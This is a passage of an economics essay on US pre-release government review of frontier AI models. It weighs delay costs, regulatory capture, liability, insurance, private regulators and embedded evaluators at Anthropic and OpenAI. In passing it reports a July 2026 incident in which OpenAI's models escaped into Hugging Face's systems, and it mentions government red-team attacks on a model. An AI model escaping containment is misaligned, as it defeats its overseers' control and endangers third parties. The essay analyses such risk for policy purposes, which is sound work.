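People who disagree about review often disagree about L, and the formula can't resolve that disagreement. Someone who fears an epidemic can support a 90-day review of models that are almost certainly harmless, while someone who expects a costly but ordinary cyberattack will find even 30 days hard to justify.

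The benefit b is what people gain from the new model over the models they already have, which is much less than everything it can do. It is smaller still if trusted partners can use the model during the wait. The chance s should count only flaws that the developer's own testers would have missed or left unfixed. AISI's attacks on GPT-5.6 led to repairs, but AISI expected to find similar weaknesses again, so the number of flaws it found may overstate how much its work raised s.

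Only days that review adds to the schedule count towards T. If the government tests a model while the developer is doing its own tests, and 25 of the 30 days overlap, review adds five days and is worthwhile once p is above 0.83 per cent. Overlapping the tests is probably the easiest improvement to make, but officials would be testing an unfinished version and would need to check the final one as well.

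False alarms, by contrast, weaken the case for review. If half of all sound models trigger one, and the developer needs another 60 days to show that the model is sound, the break-even chance for a 30-day review rises from 5 per cent to about 9.5 per cent. Officials would also learn to distrust their own warnings. If 50 models in 1,000 had a grave flaw and review caught 30 per cent of them, it would produce 15 true alarms and 475 false ones.

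### Foreign rivals

A delay prevents less harm if someone else is about to release a model with the same abilities. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an assessment from 30 June, warned that the American restrictions could allow Chinese developers to win the competition to build and sell models. If, again for illustration, a foreign model would cause half of the $100 billion loss anyway, and b rises to $75 million because some customers move abroad permanently, the break-even chance for a 30-day review triples to 15 per cent.

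Rivals are closer in some abilities than in others. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on general benchmarks, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap between open-weight and closed models in hacking at six to seven months. A 30-day delay would use up a third of the three-month general lead but only about a sixth of the lead in hacking, the ability that the American review measures. A 90-day delay would use up all of the general lead and nearly half of the lead in hacking.

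These fractions make delay look somewhat worse than it is. A developer can keep training its next model while officials review the current one, so a 30-day wait for each of six models delays every release by 30 days, rather than delaying the last by 180. The loss would grow only if the developer needed the revenue or experience from one release to build the next. American developers may also keep some of their lead during the wait. Chinese developers who train their models on the answers of American ones can't begin until those models are available, so a delay holds them back too, unless they make most of their progress on their own.

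### Repairs and gradual adoption

A six-month lead can be enough if defenders use it for repairs, as the maintainers of the Linux kernel have done. The formula above treats s as fixed, but when the danger is hacking, s grows with each week of repairs. If defenders with early access fixed a tenth of the remaining dangerous flaws every week, they would remove about 36 per cent of the danger in 30 days and 74 per cent in 90 days. With L and b as before, a 30-day delay would then be worthwhile if p was above 4.2 per cent, and a 90-day delay if p was above 6.1 per cent, both far below the earlier threshold of 15 per cent. Extending the delay from 30 to 90 days would be worthwhile only if p was above about 8 per cent.

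This argument works only if defenders have the model during the wait and their customers install the fixes. A large technology company can update its software within days, while a small hospital may take months.

Economists also have a more general argument for going slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled a new technology that raises productivity but might be misused, in an economy that learns about the danger over time. In the model, it was best to adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later. Unregulated companies did not do this if they bore only part of the damage.

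When harm is irreversible, waiting can be better than adopting a technology immediately. Suppose a technology is worth $10 billion a year for ten years if it is safe, but has a 4 per cent chance of being unsafe and doing $300 billion of permanent damage. Adopting it now has an expected value of $84 billion (0.96 × 100 − 0.04 × 300), so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if waiting a year would reveal whether it was safe, waiting would be worth $86.4 billion (0.96 × 90).

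Acemoglu and Lensman find that if the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt more slowly, because more would be lost if something went wrong. Critics of review usually draw the opposite conclusion from the speed of AI, since each month of delay then forgoes more benefits. Both effects are real, and which is larger depends on how bad the worst outcome could be.

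Waiting is useful only if people can learn without using the technology. Laboratory tests can reveal a model's hacking ability, but OpenAI discovered GPT-4o's flattery only after the public had the update. Withholding a model from everyone does not reveal harms of that kind. Acemoglu and Lensman's gradual path avoids this problem because some sectors adopt the technology while others wait. They also find that a rule treating all sectors alike helps but is generally not enough. Their work therefore supports a staged release, with caution where mistakes would be permanent, better than it supports a single official decision about whether the model may go on sale.

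## Whether review protects large firms from competition

A large developer can keep selling its current model while officials examine the next one, but a start-up waiting to launch its first model has nothing else to sell. Critics argue that the leading companies could therefore benefit from a rule that appears to burden them, and that some of these companies know they could. Economists use the term regulatory capture when a regulator comes to serve the interests of the firms it regulates. This theory fits some of what AI companies have requested since 2023, but it fits the American system of 2026 less well, because that system places most of its burden on the leading companies and exempts many of their challengers.

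### Stigler's theory

The classic statement of this argument is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and serves mainly to benefit it. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture".

Stigler argued that an industry with political influence would rather have limits on entry than money, because a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it, while a limit on entry keeps the gains with existing firms. The board that regulated American airlines did not let any new trunk carrier start between 1938 and 1971. The number of licensed interstate truckers fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to about 16,000 in 1959, although they carried far more freight in 1959.

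Like Friedman, Stigler thought such rules survive because firms in the industry care about them far more than any one voter does. He added that a concentrated industry could spend more on lobbying, and few industries are as concentrated as frontier AI.

Even a rule about safety or road damage can protect firms from competition. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to 7,000 pounds of cargo if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. Stigler found that states set stricter weight limits where railways carried freight over shorter distances and faced more competition from trucks.

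Stigler's famous sentence goes too far, as an essay in ProMarket points out. His own figures on occupational licensing were weak, and more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant. Another ProMarket essay (2021) notes that industries often oppose new regulation, so his theory is poor at explaining how regulation begins, though better at explaining what happens to it afterwards.

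### How capture could happen in AI review

The simplest way review could protect large firms is by imposing a cost that small firms are less able to bear. Suppose a review costs any developer $10 million in staff, lawyers and secure computers. That is about 0.06 per cent of a large company's $17 billion in quarterly revenue, but 20 per cent of a start-up's $50 million in total funds.

Large companies can also help write the rules. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that officials who know how little they understand a fast-changing technology turn to people who know it better, most of whom work for the dominant firms. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on the review framework before most other developers had seen it. Dean Ball observed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that large firms can gain this kind of influence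 without anyone being corrupt.

Staff who move between government and industry bring their assumptions with them. Ball himself went from the White House to OpenAI. But Collin Burns left Anthropic to run CAISI and lost the job after four days, which suggests that officials can also be hostile to a leading company. A ban on such moves would make it harder for the government to hire qualified testers, since few people outside the big developers know how to test a frontier model.

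The least visible way review can protect large firms is through a standard based on what they already do. For example, a rule might require every developer to be able to cut off a dangerous user. OpenAI and Anthropic can do this because they host their models, but a developer that publishes its weights cannot. The rule would therefore ban open-weight models even if it didn't mention them. Lyons adds that companies have fewer ways to compete when they must standardise their products to get a licence.

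How much review protects large firms depends on which models the rule covers. A start-up with $50 million can't train a frontier model, so a rule that covers only the costliest or most capable models would not apply to it. For the developers that Anthropic's proposal covers, a $10 million review would cost at most 2 per cent of annual AI revenue or 1 per cent of research spending. Training costs keep out far more competitors than review costs do.

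The threshold gives less protection to a well-funded challenger. Suppose a new company spends $100 million a month and has no earlier model to sell. A 30-day wait costs it another $100 million before its first sale, ten times the cost of the review itself. If the threshold rose with the frontier, the company would face review only once it caught up with the leading developers, which is when customers would benefit most from the extra competition. A threshold fixed at today's abilities would be worse for small developers, because many will pass it within a year or two.

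### What the companies ask for

Critics usually begin with Sam Altman's 2023 request to the Senate for a licensing agency. The Law & Liberty essay replied that investors would hesitate to back a company that might not get a licence, and that established developers could lobby officials to suppress their rivals. Lyons writes that the request surprised economists less than it surprised most people. He quotes the economist Harold Demsetz, who said that utilities had often sought regulation "because of the inconvenience of competition". But Lyons does not doubt that Altman was sincere about the risks.

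Altman's record fits the theory only in part. In 2023 he asked for licences for AI above a threshold of ability, but told the same hearing that he didn't want to slow down start-ups or open-source developers. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". OpenAI had stronger competitors by then, so if it had seen licensing mainly as protection from them, it would have had more reason to want it.

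By August 2026 the large companies wanted quite different things. The table draws on *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会* (Gao, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The last column is an inference from each company's business.

| Company | What it asks for | How it could gain |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | One national standard set by Congress, replacing state laws | Lower legal costs, though smaller rivals would save too |
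| Anthropic | Compulsory tests, independent evaluation and a government power to block dangerous models; state laws to stay unless Congress passes something as strong | Its main competitors would face the same burden |
| Google | An industry-backed body, under federal oversight, to verify voluntary safety audits; updates to existing law for particular harms | Large developers would have a say in how the body works |
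| Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia | No premature limits on open-weight models | More open models to build on, and more buyers for Nvidia's chips |

OpenAI's plan for a national standard comes closest to what Stigler described. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, wants California, New York, Illinois and other states to pass similar laws first, and Congress to then adopt the result nationwide. A company that helps shape the first few state laws would have influenced the federal law before Congress began work on it.

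Stigler's theory also applies to opponents of regulation. He remarked that butter producers would like to suppress margarine and encourage the production of bread. Nvidia sells the chips that AI models run on, so it benefits from having many models, as butter producers benefit from bread. Microsoft's interests are mixed, because it also invests in OpenAI and sells its models. Since each of these companies could profit from what it requests, we can't tell from commercial motive which of them is right about safety.

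The industry as a whole also did not ask for the review it got. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, reports that some industry officials wanted to cut the 90-day window in the May draft to 14 days. Among the companies in the table, only Anthropic wants the government to be able to block a release. The industry seems to have been resisting a burden more than seeking protection from competitors. But this is weak evidence of how the leading firms will use the system once they have adapted to it.

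Groups other than AI developers might also try to capture a reviewer. Ball points out that AI threatens the income of established groups such as lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies. If an agency could veto new models, each of these groups could lobby it for delay. Capture of this kind would hurt OpenAI as well as its smaller rivals.

### Evidence from other regulation

*The Regulation of Entry* (Djankov, La Porta and colleagues, 2002), the best-known study of rules on entry, concerns ordinary businesses. It lists every official step needed to open a standard small company in the largest city of each of 85 countries. The number of steps ranged from 2 in Canada to 21 in the Dominican Republic. On average, an entrepreneur needed about 10 steps, at least 47 business days, and fees equal to 47 per cent of annual income per person.

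The extra steps didn't seem to protect the public. Countries with more of them did not have cleaner water or fewer deaths from accidental poisoning, and fewer of their companies met international quality standards. But the study gives only weak evidence that established firms benefit. Business people reported less competition where entry was harder, but the link was no longer statistically significant once Djankov and colleagues allowed for national income. They also found no sign that listed companies were more profitable in those countries.

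The link with corruption was much stronger. At the same level of income, a country with ten fewer steps scored 0.8 of a standard deviation better on corruption, roughly the difference between Italy and France. Djankov and colleagues concluded that entry rules mostly benefit the officials who collect payments from firms. If that carries over to AI, the greater danger is that officials will trade approvals for favours, and OpenAI and Google could be among the firms that offer them. However, the study left out rules for particular industries, and comparing countries can't prove that the steps caused the corruption.

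Slow procedures may do the most harm in growing industries. In *Red Tape and Delayed Entry*, Ciccone and Papaioannou compared 45 countries using data from the 1980s. In countries where registering a business took less time, more new firms entered the industries that were expanding worldwide. AI is expanding faster than any of those industries did. However, the registration rules applied to every new firm, while the American review applies to a handful of models.

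Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law enforced since May 2018, is a closer comparison. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied the companies that supply websites with advertising, audience measurement and similar services. They visited more than 27,000 websites repeatedly during 2018, appearing to be users in France, and recorded which suppliers each site used.

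Within a week of the deadline, websites had cut their links to suppliers by 15 per cent. They were more likely to keep large suppliers, so concentration rose by 17 per cent on an index that sums the squares of the suppliers' relative shares. Google and Facebook gained most. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2020) followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration rose, with most suppliers losing market share and Google gaining it.

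The effect in the French-user data had mostly faded by the end of 2018. Only advertising, which regulators watched most closely, remained more concentrated, by 6.3 per cent, down from 25.3 per cent after the first week. Critics of regulation can reply that websites may have gone back to small suppliers because the law was barely enforced. Regulators issued few fines in 2018 and none in this industry until the end of 2020. Johnson and colleagues had no clean control group to test this explanation against others, and they measured market shares, not prices.

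How the concentration came about matters most for AI. The GDPR did not require websites to prefer Google, but they probably judged that a large supplier offered a better product or carried less legal risk. A bank choosing an AI model might reason in the same way and insist on one that the government has examined, even though no law requires it. A start-up below the threshold would then lose the contract because it was exempt from review. The existing American review leaves little room for this effect because officials publish no list of models that have passed. A public certificate would strengthen the effect, though it would be fairer to developers in other ways.

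### Early access as a commercial advantage

Review also has competitive effects on companies that will never train a frontier model. Executive Order 14409 gives trusted partners early access partly to promote "secure innovation", a purpose that could cover almost any product. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggested that membership might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

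OpenAI's experience gives an idea of what early access is worth. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the company's coding tool, Codex, as saying that GPT-6 Astra "was probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release. He said OpenAI's productivity rose so much that it moved some product launches forward from the middle of 2027 to its autumn conference. Sottiaux has an interest in praising the model, but even a much smaller gain would matter to a company whose competitor had to wait.

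The advantage also recurs with each new model. New models arrive every few months, so a software company that is always on the list would spend a month of each cycle working with better tools than a rival that is never on it.

There is a good security reason for choosing large companies. Millions of other businesses depend on systems run by Amazon and Google, so repairing a flaw in those systems early protects those businesses too. Anthropic chose both companies as partners for Mythos before Trump signed any order, so abolishing the review would not remove their advantage. The order gives the government a say in which companies are chosen, which gives companies a reason to lobby the White House as well as the developer. Allowing partners to use the model only to find and fix flaws would preserve most of the security benefit and remove most of the commercial benefit, but a developer would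 struggle to check what a partner's engineers did with it.

Delay can even help the company whose model is under review. Its own staff can usually keep using the model while officials hold back the general release. Many start-ups sell coding tools that run on OpenAI's models and compete with its own tool, Codex. During a 30-day wait, they would have the old model while OpenAI's engineers had the new one. Lyons and Law & Liberty concentrate on start-ups that build models, but start-ups that buy access to them are more numerous, and no size threshold protects them.

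### The exemption for open-weight models

The August framework covers only closed models, so Nvidia's open-weight models are exempt. In a Wall Street Journal report, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, Ramkumar (2026) says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google will probably have to take part, while SpaceX and Meta might not.

This does not fit Stigler's main argument, since the burden falls on the three leaders and spares their challengers. He did allow for exceptions. When the government limited oil imports in 1959, it gave the smallest refineries quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of the oil they processed and the largest only 3.8 per cent. He explained that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. But Nvidia and Meta are large firms, and their success in keeping open models out of the review is as much a lobbying victory as anything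 critics accuse OpenAI of seeking.

The exemption almost completely answers the capture objection for developers that publish their weights, because they do not have to pay for a review or postpone a launch. It does not help a new company that wants to charge for access to a closed model as capable as OpenAI's.

The exemption also conflicts with the argument for reviewing models early, because nobody can recall published weights. Its defenders can correctly answer that officials have usually seen the same abilities in closed models months before. But when OpenAI releases a closed model, its safeguards restrict the most dangerous uses. An open model of equal strength is the first version that anyone can run without those safeguards.

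A blanket exemption for open models is also mostly unnecessary. The framework applies only to state-of-the-art models, so an open model six months behind would fall outside it anyway. The exemption affects only open models that have caught up with the frontier, which are the ones officials would most want to examine. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that a leap in an open model's abilities could bring it under review later.

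Dropping the exemption and relying on ability alone would therefore cost small developers very little at present. The few companies able to publish a frontier model could afford a $10 million review. They would have a stronger complaint about what happens if testers find a danger. A hosted model can still go on sale with tighter safeguards, while an open-weight developer might have no remedy except to keep the weights private.

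## Liability, insurance and private audit as substitutes

Free-market critics prefer to deal with harm after it occurs, partly because a start-up that faces lawsuits instead of government review pays nothing before its first sale, and nothing afterwards if its model does no harm. Castro points to the laws on defamation and fraud, under which anyone may publish but must answer for the damage. He wants the government to focus on fixing insecure software. Other critics would rely on private auditors, or on insurers, who can charge careless firms more. Under most of these arrangements the developer still decides when to release, but it has more to lose from deciding badly. This works well for an accident costing $50 million, but not for one costing $500 billion, because most developers don't have that much to lose.

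### Four conditions

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the economist Steven Shavell, is the standard account of when lawsuits control risk better than regulation. Shavell argued that the choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. He thought society was broadly right to leave ordinary accidents to the courts and to regulate major hazards to health and the environment directly.

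Lawsuits usually make better use of what developers and victims know than government review does. A developer knows its own model better than officials do, and if it must pay for harm, it can act on that knowledge without first persuading anyone. Victims also have information that officials don't, such as the transcript of a chatbot's bad medical advice. The case for lawsuits is weaker for cyberattacks, because victims may be unable to trace them to a model, and for nuclear weapons, because officials know more about them than developers do.

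Courts also need knowledge to decide liability, and how much they need depends on the rule. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, explains that under negligence, the usual rule, injurers pay only if they took less care than they should have. A judge would have to decide how much testing a frontier model needed. That is close to the question critics say officials can't answer, although the judge would at least know what had gone wrong. Under strict liability, injurers pay for any harm they cause, so the court doesn't have to judge how careful they were.

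Victims will often struggle to sue. The criminal who used the model may be abroad or penniless, and the developer will argue that the criminal is responsible. A company that hosts its model has records of what the attacker asked for, but a developer that published its weights has none. Shavell proposes raising damages when injurers often escape liability. If victims can trace only one attack in four, a court that awards four times the harm restores the developer's incentive to be careful. This works for a $10 million attack, but not for one that causes $500 billion in harm if the developer can't pay even that amount.

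Lawsuits cost nothing until someone is hurt, whereas government reviewers must also examine harmless models. But Shavell cites estimates that lawyers, courts and the litigants' time cost a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. Chilson counts six new models in three months. At that rate, and assuming each review costs $10 million, reviewing every frontier model would cost $240 million a year, about the same as the legal costs of paying victims $240 million. Cost is therefore a poor reason to oppose reviewing a few frontier models, though it is a good reason to oppose inspecting the millions of ways people use them.

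### When the developer cannot pay

A firm is judgment-proof if it can't pay for all the harm it might cause. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) imagines an electricity company with $100 million in assets that is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant. An accident could do billions of dollars of damage, but the company can lose only its $100 million, so it may build a plant that isn't worth the risk and then spend too little on safety.

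In an example with invented numbers, a developer could spend $2 billion on a precaution that cuts the chance of a $500 billion harm from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The precaution would prevent $2.5 billion of harm on average, so it is worth the money. But if the firm has only $50 billion to lose, the precaution saves it an average of 0.5 per cent of $50 billion, or $0.25 billion, so it skips the precaution.

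Under strict liability, a firm would take this precaution only if it had more than $400 billion to lose. Shavell shows that the problem is less severe under negligence, because a firm that takes proper care is not liable. The precaution would then remove the firm's whole 1 per cent chance of having to pay, so a firm with more than $200 billion to lose would take it. But a 0.5 per cent chance of disaster would remain. Other people would bear that expected harm of $2.5 billion, and the firm would have no reason to count it when deciding whether to release the model.

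A developer's incentive to take precautions depends on how much its owners could lose, which includes the company's market value as well as its cash. Google's parent company, worth trillions of dollars, would take the precaution under either rule, but a new laboratory worth $20 billion would not. Lawsuits therefore restrain the richest developers best, while the riskiest model may come from a poorer developer in a hurry to catch up.

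Shavell lists several remedies, including safety regulation. The government could let only firms with enough assets do dangerous work, but requiring $400 billion in assets would keep out far more competitors than a $10 million review. Courts could also hold someone else responsible, such as the cloud company that hosts a small developer's model. The company would then have a strong reason to inspect the model before hosting it, and could turn the developer away without giving reasons or offering an appeal.

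### Damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks liability can be the main way to govern AI if lawmakers change liability law. His *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) responds to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who saw liability as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrived. Weil wants strict liability for frontier AI. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares developing it to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. The law already makes people pay for the harm these activities cause, even if they took reasonable precautions.

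Strict liability alone doesn't solve the judgment-proof problem, so Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes adding punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. A court would impose them after a smaller accident showed that the developer had risked a disaster too large to compensate, so that the developer pays for that disaster in advance.

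In the example above, the firm would avoid paying $450 billion of the $500 billion harm, which at a 1 per cent chance is an expected $4.5 billion. The same carelessness might also create a 10 per cent chance of a near miss, in which a model escapes from a test and does $10 million of damage. If a court would award $45 billion in punitive damages for the near miss, the firm's expected liability rises by the missing $4.5 billion. A precaution that halves both risks would then reduce that liability by about $2.5 billion, so the firm would spend the $2 billion on it.

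An American court would be unlikely to allow that award. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and this one is 4,500 times the compensation. Judges and juries would also have to estimate the chance and size of a disaster that didn't happen. They would have rival experts to help them, but would probably know less about the subject than AISI's testers.

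In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil also concedes that developers might learn to prevent the near misses without doing much to prevent the disasters. If the firm in the example could buy a $100 million filter that stopped only the small escapes, it would save $4.5 billion and leave the 1 per cent chance of catastrophe unchanged. Worse, there would be no small escapes to warn people of the larger danger. Weil would therefore set high punitive damages only where preventing the small accident also tends to prevent the large one. The escape of OpenAI's models into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 looks like a good candidate for such damages, because stronger containment would have reduced both the damage that occurred and the risk of something worse.

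His scheme also depends on a near miss happening first and on the victim being able to prove who caused it. If the first serious accident is the catastrophe, the developer will be bankrupt and unable to pay damages.

### Insurance

Liability insurance can replace a small chance of a huge loss with a yearly premium. Full cover for the $500 billion harm would cost at least $5 billion without the precaution and $2.5 billion with it, if the insurer could verify that the firm had taken it. The firm would then save $2.5 billion in premiums by spending $2 billion on the precaution. But Shavell shows that a judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy such a policy. A firm with only $50 billion to lose would spend nine-tenths of its premium on covering losses it would never have paid itself.

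This is the argument for making insurance compulsory. Shavell (2005) notes that American law already requires assets or insurance for driving, hazardous waste, construction and banking. Harvard (2026) advertised a talk in which Weil would propose compulsory cover that increases with a model's dangerous abilities.

The insurance on sale is much smaller. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began selling policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. The policies cover a business if an AI tool performs worse than expected and a customer or someone else sues. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, has AI agents audited against its own standard before it insures them.

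Many established insurers have instead moved to exclude AI risks from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional clauses for use from January 2026 that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked regulators to let them use such exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them at that time.

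The Financial Times had reported a month earlier that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though another source told the newspaper that the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is only 0.06 per cent of $500 billion. Insurers can handle many separate accidents because they don't all happen at once, but a flaw in a model that 10,000 businesses use could produce 10,000 claims in a week. Insurers also have almost no past losses on which to base a price.

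Nuclear power is an example of compulsory insurance for an extreme risk. American law requires reactor operators to buy insurance and to contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. Together, the insurance and the fund provide roughly $16 billion. Congress capped the industry's liability at that level, and the government still licenses every reactor.

If the government required $500 billion of liability cover, no developer could buy it, so none could release a model. Insurers might offer $5 billion of cover, but only after inspecting the model, so an insurer's refusal would work like a refused licence. A developer could try another insurer, though, and insurers, unlike officials, lose business by being too cautious. But insurers care only about claims they might have to pay, so they would ignore harm above the policy limit.

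### Regulators for hire

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed requiring every AI developer to hire a private regulator licensed by the government. The government would set a required outcome, such as a maximum acceptable rate of some harm, and license regulators that showed they could achieve it. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, while the government checked their results and withdrew licences from those that failed.

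This would answer part of Hayek's objection, because officials would not have to know the best way to test a model. They would still have to decide what result to require and measure whether a private regulator had achieved it. Measuring this is fairly easy for harms that happen every week, but for catastrophes that have never happened, a good regulator and a useless one would have the same record for years.

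A developer would also be tempted to hire the most lenient regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a remedy in a 2013 study of industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. The researchers assigned some auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had their readings checked. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. Private inspection can therefore work, but the improvement came from taking away the factory's choice of auditor, and that kind of choice drives competition in Hadfield and Clark's market.

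Later proposals rely more on rewards. Dean Ball's 2025 framework would let developers choose whether to join a private regulator, and would protect those that joined from some lawsuits over their customers' misuse. SB 813, a California bill from the same year that did not pass, would have given certified developers a similar defence in court. This protection might attract more developers than a voluntary scheme with no reward. But if the auditor missed a danger, the victim would also have lost the right to sue.

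### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026, both companies began letting private evaluators work inside their offices, though no law required it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be accountable for its decisions but can't publish all the relevant evidence, so it lets outsiders examine that evidence and report their conclusions. In October, it gave "employee-like access" to a team from the nonprofit METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) puts the team at six people. A Ukrainian article by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, describes the terms and reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside large banks.

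Altman had promised similar access at OpenAI in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research and Transluce as assessors. Apollo Research published its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator | Access | Right to publish | Redaction |
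|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff | Its own assessments, with no veto for Anthropic | Anthropic can require it in narrow categories set beforehand, such as customer data and model architecture; METR can say whether it was justified |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, but nothing learned from talking to staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | OpenAI can request it for confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
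| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected alignment tests | A report on released models only | OpenAI can request it for non-public information; Transluce can say if this affected its conclusions |

METR's first results from Anthropic show both the value and the limits of the arrangement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator afraid of its host would probably have left out the second finding. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted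 to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR published its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know what is missing but have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo, Apollo's staff must tell OpenAI before having any substantive conversation. Employees with bad news are unlikely to talk on those terms. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects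 to deepen the arrangements.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI approves its staff and covers the computing costs. It will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish its results on that model. The public would therefore learn least about the internal uses that Toner considers a main source of danger. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can press the company about them.

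Of the other two assessors, METR will choose its own priorities in examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks more like contract work than an audit. He praises OpenAI for choosing credible partners when nobody forced it to, but says the scheme falls well short of Altman's promise.

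These evaluators can see things that a government reviewer with 30 days and a finished model would miss, including how training shaped the model and what it did inside the company. But they need the company's permission. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, and Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. That delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could use, but less so for a finding that the company had broken its own rules. The published terms do not let any evaluator stop a release.

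### Disclosure laws

State legislators have chosen a milder form of compulsion. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. Developers must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, and they may not punish certain employees who report catastrophic risks. The penalty for a violation can reach $1 million.

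New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The version legislators passed in June would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul obtained amendments that dropped this ban and brought the law close to California's. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

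These laws meet Hayek's demand for general rules better than the secret federal framework, because developers can read them and no official has to approve a model. But no one will spend $2 billion on a precaution to avoid a $1 million fine, and a developer that honestly reports that its model is dangerous has complied with California's law.

Disclosure is more useful when combined with the other tools. An insurer can base its price on a developer's published framework, and a plaintiff can show that the developer ignored it. METR could not have said that Anthropic might have crossed an early warning threshold if Anthropic had not set one. But developers write their own frameworks, so the firm that promises the most perversely gives its critics the most to use against it.

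### The harms each tool can handle

Liability and insurance suit the everyday harms that a reviewer is least able to foresee, such as bad medical advice, a false accusation or an agent that orders the wrong parts. The victims usually know what happened, the developer can pay, and other developers learn something from each case.

A cyberattack that does $2 billion of damage is a harder case for liability. The threat of lawsuits could make OpenAI or Google guard against such an attack if investigators could trace it to their models. It would do little to prevent attacks using an open-weight model from a small laboratory, or from a Chinese company with no American assets to seize.

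If an epidemic or attack cost hundreds of billions of dollars, the developer couldn't pay, insurers wouldn't cover the loss, and damages couldn't recall published weights. Evaluators inside the company are the most promising substitute for government review in such cases, because they might notice the danger early. They would still depend on the developer to act on their findings, unless a statute required developers to admit accredited auditors and gave someone the power to respond.

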